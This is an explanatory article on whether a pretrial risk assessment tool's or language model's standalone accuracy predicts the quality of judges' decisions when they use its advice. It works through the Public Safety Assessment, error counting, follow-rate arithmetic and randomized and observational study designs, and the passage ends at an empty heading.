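# Does a model's accuracy on its own predict how judges decide when they use its advice?

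## What is the difference between testing a model and testing a judge who uses it?

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that uses facts such as a person's age and criminal record to score how likely they are to miss a court date or commit a new crime. American courts use these scores mainly to help decide who waits for trial in jail and how to sentence people found guilty. A judge reads the score alongside the rest of the file and makes the decision. More recently, some courts have also given their judges language models, such as GPT or Claude, which write text, including legal reasoning, in answer to a prompt.

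Researchers can test a model by comparing its output directly with what happened, which measures its standalone accuracy. They can also test how it affects judges, by showing them the output in some cases but not others and comparing the assisted decisions with the unaided ones. The first test needs only old records, while the second needs working judges, live cases and often years of follow-up. Most research has used the first test, and it is still an open question whether a good result on it predicts a good result on the second.

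### What the judge decides

In criminal justice, algorithms are used most often at the first hearing after an arrest and at sentencing, according to Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Algorithms could in theory inform almost any step between arrest and punishment.

At the first hearing, often called a bail hearing, the judge decides whether to release the arrestee while the case is pending, and on what conditions. Because the law still presumes the arrestee innocent, there is broad agreement that courts should avoid jail before trial unless release carries a high enough risk. Judges usually consider the risk that the arrestee will not return to court and the risk that they will commit a new crime while the case is pending. Arizona and Iowa direct judges to consider both, while Imai and colleagues cite a New York statute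 that concerns only the risk of missing court.

Much of the evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the official at the hearing is a court commissioner ("judge" here includes commissioners). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the main choice there as between a signature bond, where the arrestee signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and cash bail, where the arrestee must deposit money with the court before leaving jail. Some people pay the bail and leave, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them. "Release" in this literature therefore usually means the judge's order, whether or not the defendant left jail.

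The judge also sees a lot of information besides the score. In Dane County, this includes a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, sometimes a defence lawyer's description of the person's job and family, and sometimes further details from the prosecutor. In four Utah counties, by contrast, judges make the first decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or lawyers' arguments (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*).

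A risk score used at sentencing can influence whether someone goes to prison or serves a sentence in the community, how long the sentence lasts, and whether it carries restrictions such as electronic tagging (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*). Prediction is a smaller part of the decision here, because judges also weigh what the crime deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. A judge who gives a long sentence to a low-risk person may therefore have assessed the risk correctly.

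A judge may see a language model's answer before forming a view, or may use the model only to tidy the wording of a ruling already made. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment in Pakistan with 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts, some of whom received an assistant named JudgeGPT. The judges mostly asked it for legal research, editing and drafting. In about a fifth of requests, they asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

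### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Most of the court experiments in later sections use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). A foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for its development, and dozens of American jurisdictions now give it to judges. It is simple enough to calculate by hand.

Court staff look up nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, any earlier misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, any missed court dates in the past two years, any older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not inputs. Each fact adds points to one or more of three totals, one for missing court, one for a new arrest and one for a new violent arrest.

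In an invented case, a 21-year-old man is under arrest for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending, has one misdemeanor conviction, and missed one court date last year. The point values below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a fact sheet from an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. A dash means the fact does not count toward that total.

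| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed date | 0 | – | – |
| No earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 0 | – |
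| **Total points** | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **no flag** |

Fixed rules convert the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6, where higher means riskier. For example, seven or eight points for a new arrest become a score of 5. The third total produces only a yes-or-no violence flag, which is yes at four points or more.

A second instrument, which the Dane County researchers call the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into advice, such as a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Local officials write it, so it differs from place to place. According to *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), the main rule Dane County used during its trial was to recommend a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. A violence flag, an extradition or one of several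 serious violent charges automatically led to a cash bail recommendation.

Under that rule, the shoplifter gets a recommendation of cash bail because he scores 5 for a new arrest. If he were 23, he would lose the two points for age, his score would drop to 4, and the recommendation would be a signature bond. The recommendation also depends on the jurisdiction. The matrix in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* places the 21-year-old at the fourth of five risk levels and recommends release with intensive supervision. A violence flag in New Orleans moves a person up one level.

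The scores also leave out things that most people would expect a judge to care about. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* points out, and many jurisdictions add special guidance for such cases. (The release conditions matrix is the initiative's current name for the local framework. Its sample versions contain neither detention nor cash bail, so Dane County's old rule is no longer the model that it offers.)

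The judge receives a printout or computer file with the scores, the nine facts behind them and the recommendation. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. A decision against it is called an override.

This two-part design complicates testing the tool alone. A study may find that the scores sort people reasonably well, but the recommendation may still be too harsh because someone in the county set the cutoff at 5.

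### Counting errors

A bail decision is a false positive if it restricts someone who would have complied if released, and a false negative if it releases someone who then fails to comply. These terms describe errors both in a judge's actual decisions and in the decisions that would follow from the tool's recommendations.

Imagine five arrestees with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and suppose that we somehow know how each would behave if released. The people who scored 3 and 5 would miss court. The other three would turn up. Now compare two cut-offs:

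- Cash bail for a score of 5 only. This catches one person who would miss court and lets the other go, which is one false negative. Four decisions out of five are right.
- Cash bail for scores of 3 and above. This catches both, and also restricts the person with a 4, who would have turned up. That is one false positive, and again four out of five are right.

Plain accuracy is 80% in both cases, though the harm falls on different people. Data can't settle which error is worse, because that depends on values. Accuracy also makes a tool look better than it is when the outcome it predicts is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, their review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a formula that predicts "no crime" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time.

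Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who fails has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who complies, with ties counted as half. In the example, two people fail and three comply, which makes six possible pairs. The person with a 5 outscores all three who comply, and the person with a 3 outscores two of them but not the one with a 4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is about 0.83. Coin-flipping would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. One review of pretrial instruments found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

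The AUC is the same whichever cut-off the county picks, so it is useful for comparing tools but can't show how many people a given cut-off would wrongly restrict. It also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are realistic. A tool that overestimates everyone's risk can still rank people well, a problem that *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* raises for a related family of tools. Researchers call the match between predicted and actual rates calibration, and they seldom check it. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies of sentencing tools, and two reported it.

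Unlike in the example, nobody in a real court knows how all five people would have behaved if released, because a person in jail has no chance to miss court or to stay out of trouble in the community. This is called the selective labels problem, and it affects tests of both tools and judges.

### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that arguments about courtroom algorithms often run together.

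The first is predictive validity: how close do the tool's predictions come to what people actually do? An AUC is one kind of answer.

The second question is whether the tool predicts better than an unaided judge. The tool uses only the recorded facts, *X*, so its prediction is some function *f(X)*. The judge's prediction is *g(X, U, ε)*, where *U* is relevant information that the tool has no field for, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the judge's fatigue. The extra information may make the judge more accurate than the tool, but the noise may make the judge less accurate.

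The third question is whether receiving the tool's output changes what the judge decides. Answering it requires comparing decisions made with the advice to decisions made without it, whereas the first two questions concerned predictions. A judge can believe all of the tool's predictions and still order cash bail because of something else in the file.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A tool with an AUC of 0.67 predicts better than chance, but a judge who has read the police affidavit might predict better than the tool. A tool that predicts better than judges may change nothing if they ignore it, and it can do harm if they follow it mostly in the cases where it is wrong. A tool that predicts worse than the judge overall could still help if it is right in some cases where the judge is wrong and the judge can tell which ones. Green and Chen (2019) concluded in *Disparate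 Interactions* that a risk assessment's own accuracy is only of indirect concern, since the tool is there to inform somebody else's decision.

Official testing mostly covers the model and not the judge who uses it. California requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools at least once every three years, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page. The statute defines "validate" as measuring the tool's accuracy, reliability and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity, and the definition does not mention judges. The council's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), produced for the Pretrial Pilot Program, covers 23,353 bookings of people released before trial and states that it did not examine how judges used the tools.

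More recently, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) examined 10,872 New Mexico felony cases in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*. They found that 90% of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court turned up, against 48.5% of those with the highest, and recommended that the state keep using the PSA to support judges' decisions. The figures are good evidence that the scores sort people by risk. But the study did not compare judges who had the scores with judges who lacked them, so its data cannot test the recommendation's assumption that the scores help judges decide.

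The assumption that a model's standalone accuracy carries over to the decisions judges make with it is worth checking because it has already failed at least once. In the Dane County trial, giving judges the PSA shifted their bail decisions modestly and left rates of new crime and missed court dates about the same. If the assumption held, a court could test a tool on old records and adopt it with some confidence. Otherwise, a court can validate its tool on schedule for years without learning whether the tool has improved judges' decisions.

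Researchers have tested language models alone in much the same way. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners found citations of provisions that do not exist, and warned that the writing "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Whether such writing misleads a busy judge depends on how carefully the judge reads it, which an exam for models cannot measure. Legal arguments are also harder to grade than bail predictions, because there is no later event to check them against, such as whether the person comes to court.

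## How can an accurate model leave judges' decisions no better?

Advice can only improve a decision by changing it. If a judge would have released someone and the tool also recommends release, the tool changes nothing. So a tool's effect depends mostly on how often the judge would have disagreed with it, how often the tool is right in those cases, and whether the judge follows it when it is right but not when it is wrong.

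### The arithmetic

Suppose that a judge chooses between two options, such as a signature bond and cash bail, and that one of them is correct in each case. When the judge and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Four numbers then determine what the advice does to accuracy:

- *d* is the disagreement rate, the share of all cases in which the unaided judge would decide against the model's recommendation.
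- *m* is the share of those disagreements in which the model is right.
- *f1* is the follow rate when the model is right, meaning how often a judge who would have decided otherwise adopts the advice.
- *f2* is the follow rate when the model is wrong.

The model is right and the judge wrong in a share *d × m* of all cases. The judge gives way in a fraction *f1* of these, and each time a wrong decision becomes a right one. The judge is right and the model wrong in a share *d × (1 − m)*. The judge gives way in a fraction *f2* of these, and each time a right decision becomes a wrong one. Therefore:

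assisted accuracy = unaided accuracy + *d* × [*m* × *f1* − (1 − *m*) × *f2*]

The model's own accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through *d* and *m*, and the follow rates can outweigh it.

Take 1,000 invented bail cases. The unaided judge gets 700 right and the model gets 800 right. They disagree in 300 cases, and the model is right in 200 of those. Here is what happens to three judges who start out equally good but respond to the advice differently:

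| Follow rate when model is right | Follow rate when model is wrong | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40 | 20 | 720 |
| 60% | 10% | 120 | 10 | 810 |
| 10% | 40% | 20 | 40 | 680 |

All three judges use the same model, which is 80% accurate. The first judge improves a little, the second does better than the model, and the third decides less accurately with it than without it. This last result could happen if the model's correct advice mostly comes in cases where the judge is confidently wrong, and its mistakes come in cases where the judge is unsure and easily swayed.

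Advice improves a judge's decisions if it corrects more errors than it causes, which means *m × f1* > (1 − *m*) × *f2*. In the example, the model is right in two out of three disagreements, so the advice helps as long as *f2* is less than twice *f1*.

Beating the model is harder. A judge who always followed the advice would match the model's 800 correct decisions. Each time the judge rejects wrong advice, that total rises by one, and each time the judge rejects right advice, it falls by one. So to beat the model, the judge has to reject more wrong advice than right advice: (1 − *m*) × (1 − *f2*) > *m* × (1 − *f1*). The second judge rejects 90 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones, and so makes 810 correct decisions, 10 more than the model.

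If the two follow rates are equal, as they are for the first judge, assisted accuracy falls between the judge's accuracy and the model's. A judge who can't tell good advice from bad therefore can't beat whichever of the two is more accurate alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance & Decision Quality*, prove a similar result. They also show that the more accurate a model is, the less often a person can override it and still beat it. To beat a model that is 70% accurate, a person's final decisions must match its recommendations in more than 40% of cases, and to beat one that is 90% accurate, in more than 80%.

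In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with a model's answer. The model was 86% accurate in ordinary testing, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. In the group that saw plain advice, people who disagreed with the model followed it about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. This is close to the equal-rates case, where the formula predicts a fall in accuracy from 55.5% to about 54%, and the measured figure was 53.9%. A second group got the same advice with the influential words highlighted, and its accuracy rose by about 2.5 points. Equally accurate advice therefore lowered accuracy in one group and raised it in the other, though online workers sorting hotel reviews are very different from judges.

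More often, advice improves people's decisions but doesn't make them better than the model's. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI in studies from 2020 to 2023 did better on average than people alone, but not better than AI alone. In one task, which also used fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people with the AI 69% and people alone 55%.

In the interim trial data from Dane County that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge's unaided decision went against the PSA recommendation in 30% of cases. When the judge had the recommendation, this fell by about 5.6 percentage points. If the advice only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, the judge switched to it in slightly under one in five disagreements. Even if every switch was correct, accuracy could then have risen by at most 5.6 points. Because of the selective labels problem,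 nobody can calculate *m* directly from the records.

### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

How often the judge and the model disagree depends on how often both are wrong on the same case, as well as on how accurate each is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the disagreement rate as the judge's error rate plus the model's error rate, minus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. In the example, this is 30% + 20% − 2 × 10% = 30%.

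In the next table, the judge stays at 700 and the model at 800, and only the number of errors they share changes. The last two columns use the follow rates of the second and third judges described earlier.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Only the model right | Only the judge right | Best possible result | Follow rates 60% and 10% | Follow rates 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
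| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 760 | 710 |
| 100 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 900 | 810 | 680 |
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | 860 | 650 |

In the top row, the model is wrong only where the judge is wrong too, so the judge can't beat the model by choosing when to follow it and when to override it. Researchers call it complementarity when a pair does better than either member alone, which requires each to be right in some cases where the other is wrong. Separate errors help a judge who can tell good advice from bad, but they do more harm than shared errors would to a judge who can't.

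Experiments outside the courts fit this explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found smaller gains from AI assistance in a task where the AI's errors overlapped more with people's. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), when methods were used to help people decide when to trust an AI, the person and AI together performed only about 3–4% better than either alone, because there were few cases that only one of them could get right.

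A more accurate model can help less if its errors overlap more with the judge's. Suppose a court replaces the model that gets 800 cases right with one that gets 850 right, but the judge also gets all 150 of the new model's errors wrong. The judge and the new model then disagree in only 150 cases, and the model is right in all of them. If the judge follows the model in 60% of those cases, the judge corrects 90 errors and gets 790 cases right, compared with 810 using the less accurate model. Something like this might happen where the judge decides mostly from the criminal record and the new tool relies on that record more heavily than the old one did.

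### When the model's mistakes are hard to spot

How often judges follow advice depends partly on whether they have any clue that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 110 people who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. Participants then saw an AI's answer and its confidence rating, and could revise their answer.

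For one group of participants, the AI was right 66% of the time, but its confidence ratings were no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. For another group, the AI was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was nearly always higher when it was right. Both groups scored 57% before they saw the advice. Afterward, the group with the more accurate AI scored 67%, and the group with the less accurate AI scored 78%. The second group improved more, even though its AI was slightly less accurate than the participants themselves, because they could tell from its confidence ratings when to ignore it.

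I expect a smaller effect in court. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial, so they got plenty of practice at reading the ratings. A judge at a bail hearing gets no such feedback and may never hear what happened to most defendants. The PSA doesn't come with a confidence rating either, although a judge can guess from a score right at the cut-off that the recommendation was a close call. Li and Steyvers also point out that the reversal disappears if the person is only guessing, because that person should always defer to the model, and then only the model's accuracy matters.

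Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, take the idea further and argue for deliberately giving up some accuracy. If people accept confident recommendations and work out uncertain cases themselves, improving the model on the uncertain cases does not help them. The researchers therefore trained models to do well where a simulated user would rely on them. The results on real data were not encouraging. On recidivism records, one retrained model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. The expected score of the user and model together rose slightly, but their score from actual right and wrong calls fell. The reasoning seems sound, but these results give a court little reason to prefer a less accurate tool.

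Better advice may also make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and found that recruiters with higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Dell'Acqua proposes that a good assistant gives people less reason to make an effort. In the formula, the model's accuracy rises, but so does *f2*, because an inattentive person accepts more of the model's remaining mistakes.

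Follow rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the case being decided. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) model judges who defer to a tool more often when they see it in more cases, and less often when it flags too many people as high risk or they notice its errors. These assumptions come from psychology and other fields and still need testing on judges. If they are roughly right, a county that buys a better tool or moves its cut-off can't make a reliable forecast by putting the old follow rates into the formula.

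### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes the follow rates as given, but they depend partly on private information. Suppose a defence lawyer explains that the defendant missed a court date because he was in hospital. The PSA still counts the missed date, but the judge has a good reason to reject a recommendation of cash bail. Without the lawyer's explanation, the judge might have accepted it. The model is equally accurate either way, so a follow rate measured in one courtroom may not apply in another where judges learn less about the defendant. A follow rate from a laboratory study may apply even less well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants usually see only tidy, relevant facts, while judges have to deal with police reports, victim statements and much else.

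The formula also assumes that the judge is trying to predict behaviour, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. A judge may agree that a 21-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a lighter sentence, because young people deserve some mercy or because the crime was minor. The formula would count this as rejecting correct advice. In a Virginia study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, the defendant's age was one predictor of more lenient departures from a sentencing tool's advice. The weight given to each kind of error also matters. When the unaided judge in Dane County disagreed with the PSA, the PSA was harsher in 195 cases and more lenient in 89, so following it more often would have meant more cash bail overall. A court that particularly wants to avoid restricting people needlessly could give false positives more weight, and the same changes in decisions might then count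 as a loss.

Advice can also change a judge's decision even when the judge already agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of their measures of reliance because nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed with the advice relied on it. But a judge who was going to release someone, as the tool recommends, might notice an old missed court date on the printout and order cash bail instead. In the worked example, the judge and the model are both right in 600 cases. If the printout led the judge to abandon the right answer in 5% of them, the judge would make 30 new errors, more than the first judge's gain of 20. The printout could also help by prompting the judge to reconsider some of the 100 cases that both would have got wrong.

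With more than two options, the judge and the model can disagree and both be wrong. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the final choice can also be one that neither proposed at first. A judge who is unsure whether to require no bail or a large sum may set a small one. Dane County judges can also order monitoring, drug testing or no contact with a particular person, and a comparison of only signature bonds and cash bail leaves these out.

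Finally, a better decision may not change whether a defendant comes to court. Suppose advice leads a judge to order cash bail for 40 people who would have missed court on a signature bond. All 40 count as corrected errors in the formula. But if 15 of them pay and go home, only 25 stay in jail, and those 15 may still miss court, even with money at stake. A court that wants fewer missed hearings therefore has to count missed hearings as well as correct decisions.

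## How can researchers tell whether advice improved decisions?

In an invented example, the person who makes up the cases decides which defendants would have come to court. Real court records show this only for some defendants, and they don't show what the judge was trying to achieve. A trial that gives judges advice in randomly chosen cases avoids most of the first problem and part of the second. Other research designs require less of the court but rely on stronger assumptions.

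### What court records leave out

Selective labels can make it hard to tell whether even one decision was right. In the Utah trial run by Imai and colleagues, judges who had not seen the PSA ordered cash bail for some people whom it would have recommended releasing, and released others. Within two years, 14.0% of those given cash bail had a new arrest, compared with 9.8% of those released.

The 14.0% describes what people did after judges ordered cash bail, so it doesn't show that the judges had spotted the riskier people. Some of these people may have spent part of the two years in jail, where the study could not count a new crime against them, so their rate might have been higher if they had been released instead. Cash bail might also have made some people more likely to reoffend, perhaps because they lost a job, in which case their rate would have been lower if they had been released.

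Researchers also learn little by filling in the missing outcomes with extreme guesses. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to estimate what share of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than the city's risk algorithm. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that every detained person would have complied or that every one would have failed.

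Judges may also care about things the data do not measure, known as omitted payoffs. Suppose a judge releases a woman who is likely to miss court because she is the only carer for her young son. She misses court, and the researchers count her release as a false negative. But the judge may have known the risk and accepted it for the child's sake, in which case a better prediction would not have changed the decision.

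In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so it is reasonable to treat bad predictions of either as mistakes. Even there, a judge might worry more about new arrests than about missed court dates, or favour some defendants for reasons that the law forbids. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis for each kind of misconduct, and for groups of defendants who differed in race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge. The results were similar, so such preferences probably don't explain them. This argument would be much harder to make about sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims.

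The usual way of counting correct decisions also ignores what cash bail would achieve. It treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have failed if released. Imai and colleagues note that this combines "preventable" cases, where cash bail would stop a new crime, with "hopeless" ones, where the person would be rearrested either way. Someone who would stay out of trouble if released may also be a "backlash" case, whom cash bail would push into crime. In a hopeless case, cash bail has downsides and no benefit, yet the usual count records a success. Separating these cases takes extra assumptions, because nobody can see how the same person behaves both with and without cash bail. Most studies look only at behaviour on release.

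### Randomizing advice across cases

In a randomized trial, whether the judge sees the tool's output depends on something unrelated to the case. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA only in even-numbered cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this design is enough to estimate how advice changed the number of errors, even though nobody can count the errors in either group.

The argument takes four steps:

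1. If a judge releases someone, the records show whether that person failed (a false negative) or complied (a correct release).
2. If a judge orders cash bail, the records don't show whether the person would have complied if released (a false positive) or failed (a correct restriction).
3. Randomization makes the two groups alike, apart from chance differences. The same share of each group would therefore comply if released. Everyone who would comply is either a correct release or a false positive, so these two numbers must add up to the same total in both groups.
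4. If advice increases correct releases by some number, it must reduce false positives by the same number.

In other words, the change in false positives equals minus the change in correct releases. (One line of the published paper leaves out the minus sign, but the theorem after it is right.) This gives:

change in errors = change in failed releases − change in successful releases

Here is an invented example:

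| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and failed | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Released and complied | 500 | 530 | +30 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 | −20 |

Judges with advice make 10 fewer false negatives. They also make 30 more correct releases, and therefore 30 fewer false positives, so they make 40 fewer errors in total.

The number of people who would comply if released could be anything from 530 to 800, because the records fit every number in that range. The next table tries three possibilities:

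| Would comply if released | False positives without advice | False positives with advice | All errors without advice | All errors with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 30 | 0 | 230 | 190 |
| 650 | 150 | 120 | 350 | 310 |
| 800 | 300 | 270 | 500 | 460 |

The trial can't show whether the unaided judges were wrong in 23% of cases or in 50%, but advice removes 40 errors in every row. Comparing only how many people the two groups of judges released would have shown that advice led to 20 more releases, but not whether that was good or bad.

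The argument also works if judges use information the researchers never see, such as a defence lawyer's explanation for a missed court date. Such explanations should come up about equally often in both groups, so they don't bias the comparison.

It needs two other assumptions. The first is that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge tells an arrestee that the computer rates him as high risk, and this frightens him into coming to court, the two groups no longer behave alike on release. Such an effect is very unlikely in the Utah trial, where judges decided from electronic files and never met the arrestee. The second is that advice in one case does not affect decisions in other cases. To make this more plausible, both research teams analysed only each person's first arrest during the study.

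Real groups also differ by chance, so the result has a margin of error. A small trial can easily miss a modest improvement.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Advice may reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this by setting the cost of a false negative at 1 and the cost of a false positive at some number ℓ, which leads to:

change in cost = change in failed releases − ℓ × change in successful releases

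Suppose that advice raises failed releases from 200 to 220 and successful releases from 500 to 530. That adds 20 false negatives and removes 30 false positives. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the total loss changes by 20 − 30ℓ. The advice reduces the loss by 10 if both errors are equally bad (ℓ = 1), but increases it by 5 if a false positive is only half as bad. The two effects cancel out when ℓ is two-thirds.

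Researchers can't choose ℓ for a court, but they can report which values of ℓ make the advice helpful, which make it harmful, and which leave the evidence inconclusive. People who disagree about how bad it is to restrict someone needlessly can then use the same results.

This weighting does not solve the problem of omitted payoffs. Randomization helps if judges give the same weight to their other aims with and without advice, because the "errors" those aims produce then appear equally in both groups and cancel out. But a printout of risk scores might lead a judge to think more about risk and less about the arrestee's children. Measured errors would then fall partly because the judge gave less weight to something the researchers weren't measuring.

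### Comparing judges with the model alone

A court may also want to know whether the model would do better alone. The law often requires a person to make the final decision, so an experiment will rarely include a group of cases that the model decides. Researchers can still work out what the model would have recommended in each case and compare that with the judge's decision.

When the judge and the model agree, researchers have no difference to measure. If the judge released someone for whom the model recommends cash bail, researchers can check the records to see who was right. They can't do this when the judge ordered cash bail and the model recommends release, because nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released.

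In the 1,000 cases without advice, the judge released 700 people and ordered cash bail for 300. Suppose the model would have ordered cash bail for 150 of those released, of whom 60 failed and 90 complied. In these cases, the model corrects 60 errors and introduces 90, so it makes 30 more errors than the judge. Suppose also that the model would have released 100 of the people given cash bail. Here it makes 100 fewer errors than the judge if all of them would have complied, and 100 more if none would have. Overall, the model makes between 70 fewer errors than the judge and 130 more.

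This range, called a bound, is too wide to support a conclusion. Data from the other half of the trial can narrow it, because the two groups are alike. If judges with advice release more of the people whom the model would release, researchers can see how more of those people behave. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, the range also tends to be narrower when the judge agrees with the model more often.

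Bounds can be quite informative about a harsh model. Suppose another model would have ordered cash bail for 250 of the people whom the judge released, of whom 60 failed and 190 complied, and would have released only 20 of those given cash bail. The model makes 130 more errors than the judge in the 250 cases, where the outcomes are known. The outcomes of the other 20 cases are unknown but can change this difference by at most 20 in either direction, so the model makes between 110 and 150 more errors than the judge overall.

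This conclusion can reverse depending on how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. Here the judge is better if a false positive is more than about 0.35 times as bad, and the model is better if it is less than about 0.21 times as bad. Between those values, researchers can't tell from the records which is better. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the unaided judge in most disagreements, which is the more informative kind of disagreement.

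Researchers can use the same method to test a model that was not part of the trial, as long as it can give an answer for every past case. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with the language model Llama 3, without showing its answers to a judge.

With a stronger assumption, researchers can replace the range with a single estimate. In Utah, Imai and colleagues obtained the materials that judges saw, including the arresting officer's sworn account. They assumed that among arrestees with similar files, the judge's choice between release and cash bail was unrelated to how the arrestees would behave if released. This let them use the people whom judges released to estimate how similar people given cash bail would have behaved. To compare the officers' accounts, they used a language model to turn the text into numbers.

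This assumption is fairly plausible in Utah, because judges there make the first decision without a hearing. It would be much less plausible in Dane County, where a judge may react to something a lawyer says in court. The comparison also requires judges to make different decisions about similar files. If every judge orders cash bail for a certain type of case, researchers have no released people of that type to compare.

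### Courts that did not run a trial

Most courts that use a risk assessment instrument have never randomized who sees its advice. Researchers can still search the records for something that changed the advice but had little to do with the defendant.

One option is to compare defendants just above and just below a score cut-off. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool gives each defendant up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, and converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. A defendant just below a cut-off may get a recommendation of release, while an almost identical defendant just above it gets a recommendation of detention. If judges treat the two very differently, the recommendation is probably the reason.

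This comparison is valid only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and nobody adjusts the points to get the recommendation they want. It covers only people near the cut-off, not those with very high or very low scores. Judges on both sides of the cut-off have seen the tool's output, so the comparison measures the effect of one recommendation against another, not the effect of advice against unaided decisions.

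This method is hard to apply to the PSA because the PSA uses so few points. As with the 21-year-old shoplifter, the points for age alone can change the recommendation, and a judge might treat a younger person differently just because they are young.

Researchers can also compare decisions before and after a court introduces a tool. This measures the effect of the whole reform in everyday use, including any training or new rules introduced with the tool. But the mix of defendants may change at the same time. If the police stop arresting people for minor drug offences, the remaining arrestees may be riskier on average, and failures may rise even if judges decide exactly as before. Comparing the court with others that adopted the tool later, or not at all, helps if they would all otherwise have followed similar trends. Calculating false positives from correct releases also requires the people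 arrested before and after the change to be alike.

Angelova and colleagues instead used differences between bail judges. In the city they studied, chance more or less determined which judge got a case, and some judges were much stricter than others. Because strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to infer how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

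In an invented example of the method, some judges release 70% of the people with a score of 3 or lower, and 14% of those released fail. Other judges release 80%, of whom 16% fail, and the most lenient release 90%, of whom 18% fail. The failure rate rises by two percentage points for each ten-point increase in the release rate, so a judge who released everyone in this group would presumably see about 20% fail. An algorithm that released everyone with a score of 3 or lower would have the same expected failure rate.

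Suppose this algorithm would release 60% of defendants. The researchers compare it with judges who also release 60%. If 22% of the people released by one of these judges fail, the judge's overrides have raised the failure rate by two percentage points. Equal release rates are important because a strict judge can achieve a low failure rate by releasing very few people.

The last step, from 90% to 100%, is the weak point. Lenient judges may still detain the few people who are obviously dangerous, in which case the true rate for everyone would be above 20%. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending the line, including one that stops at the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest, and got similar answers. Their design can show whether judges who see the algorithm's advice do better than the algorithm alone, but not whether they do better than they would without the advice,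 because all the judges had it.

### Vignette experiments

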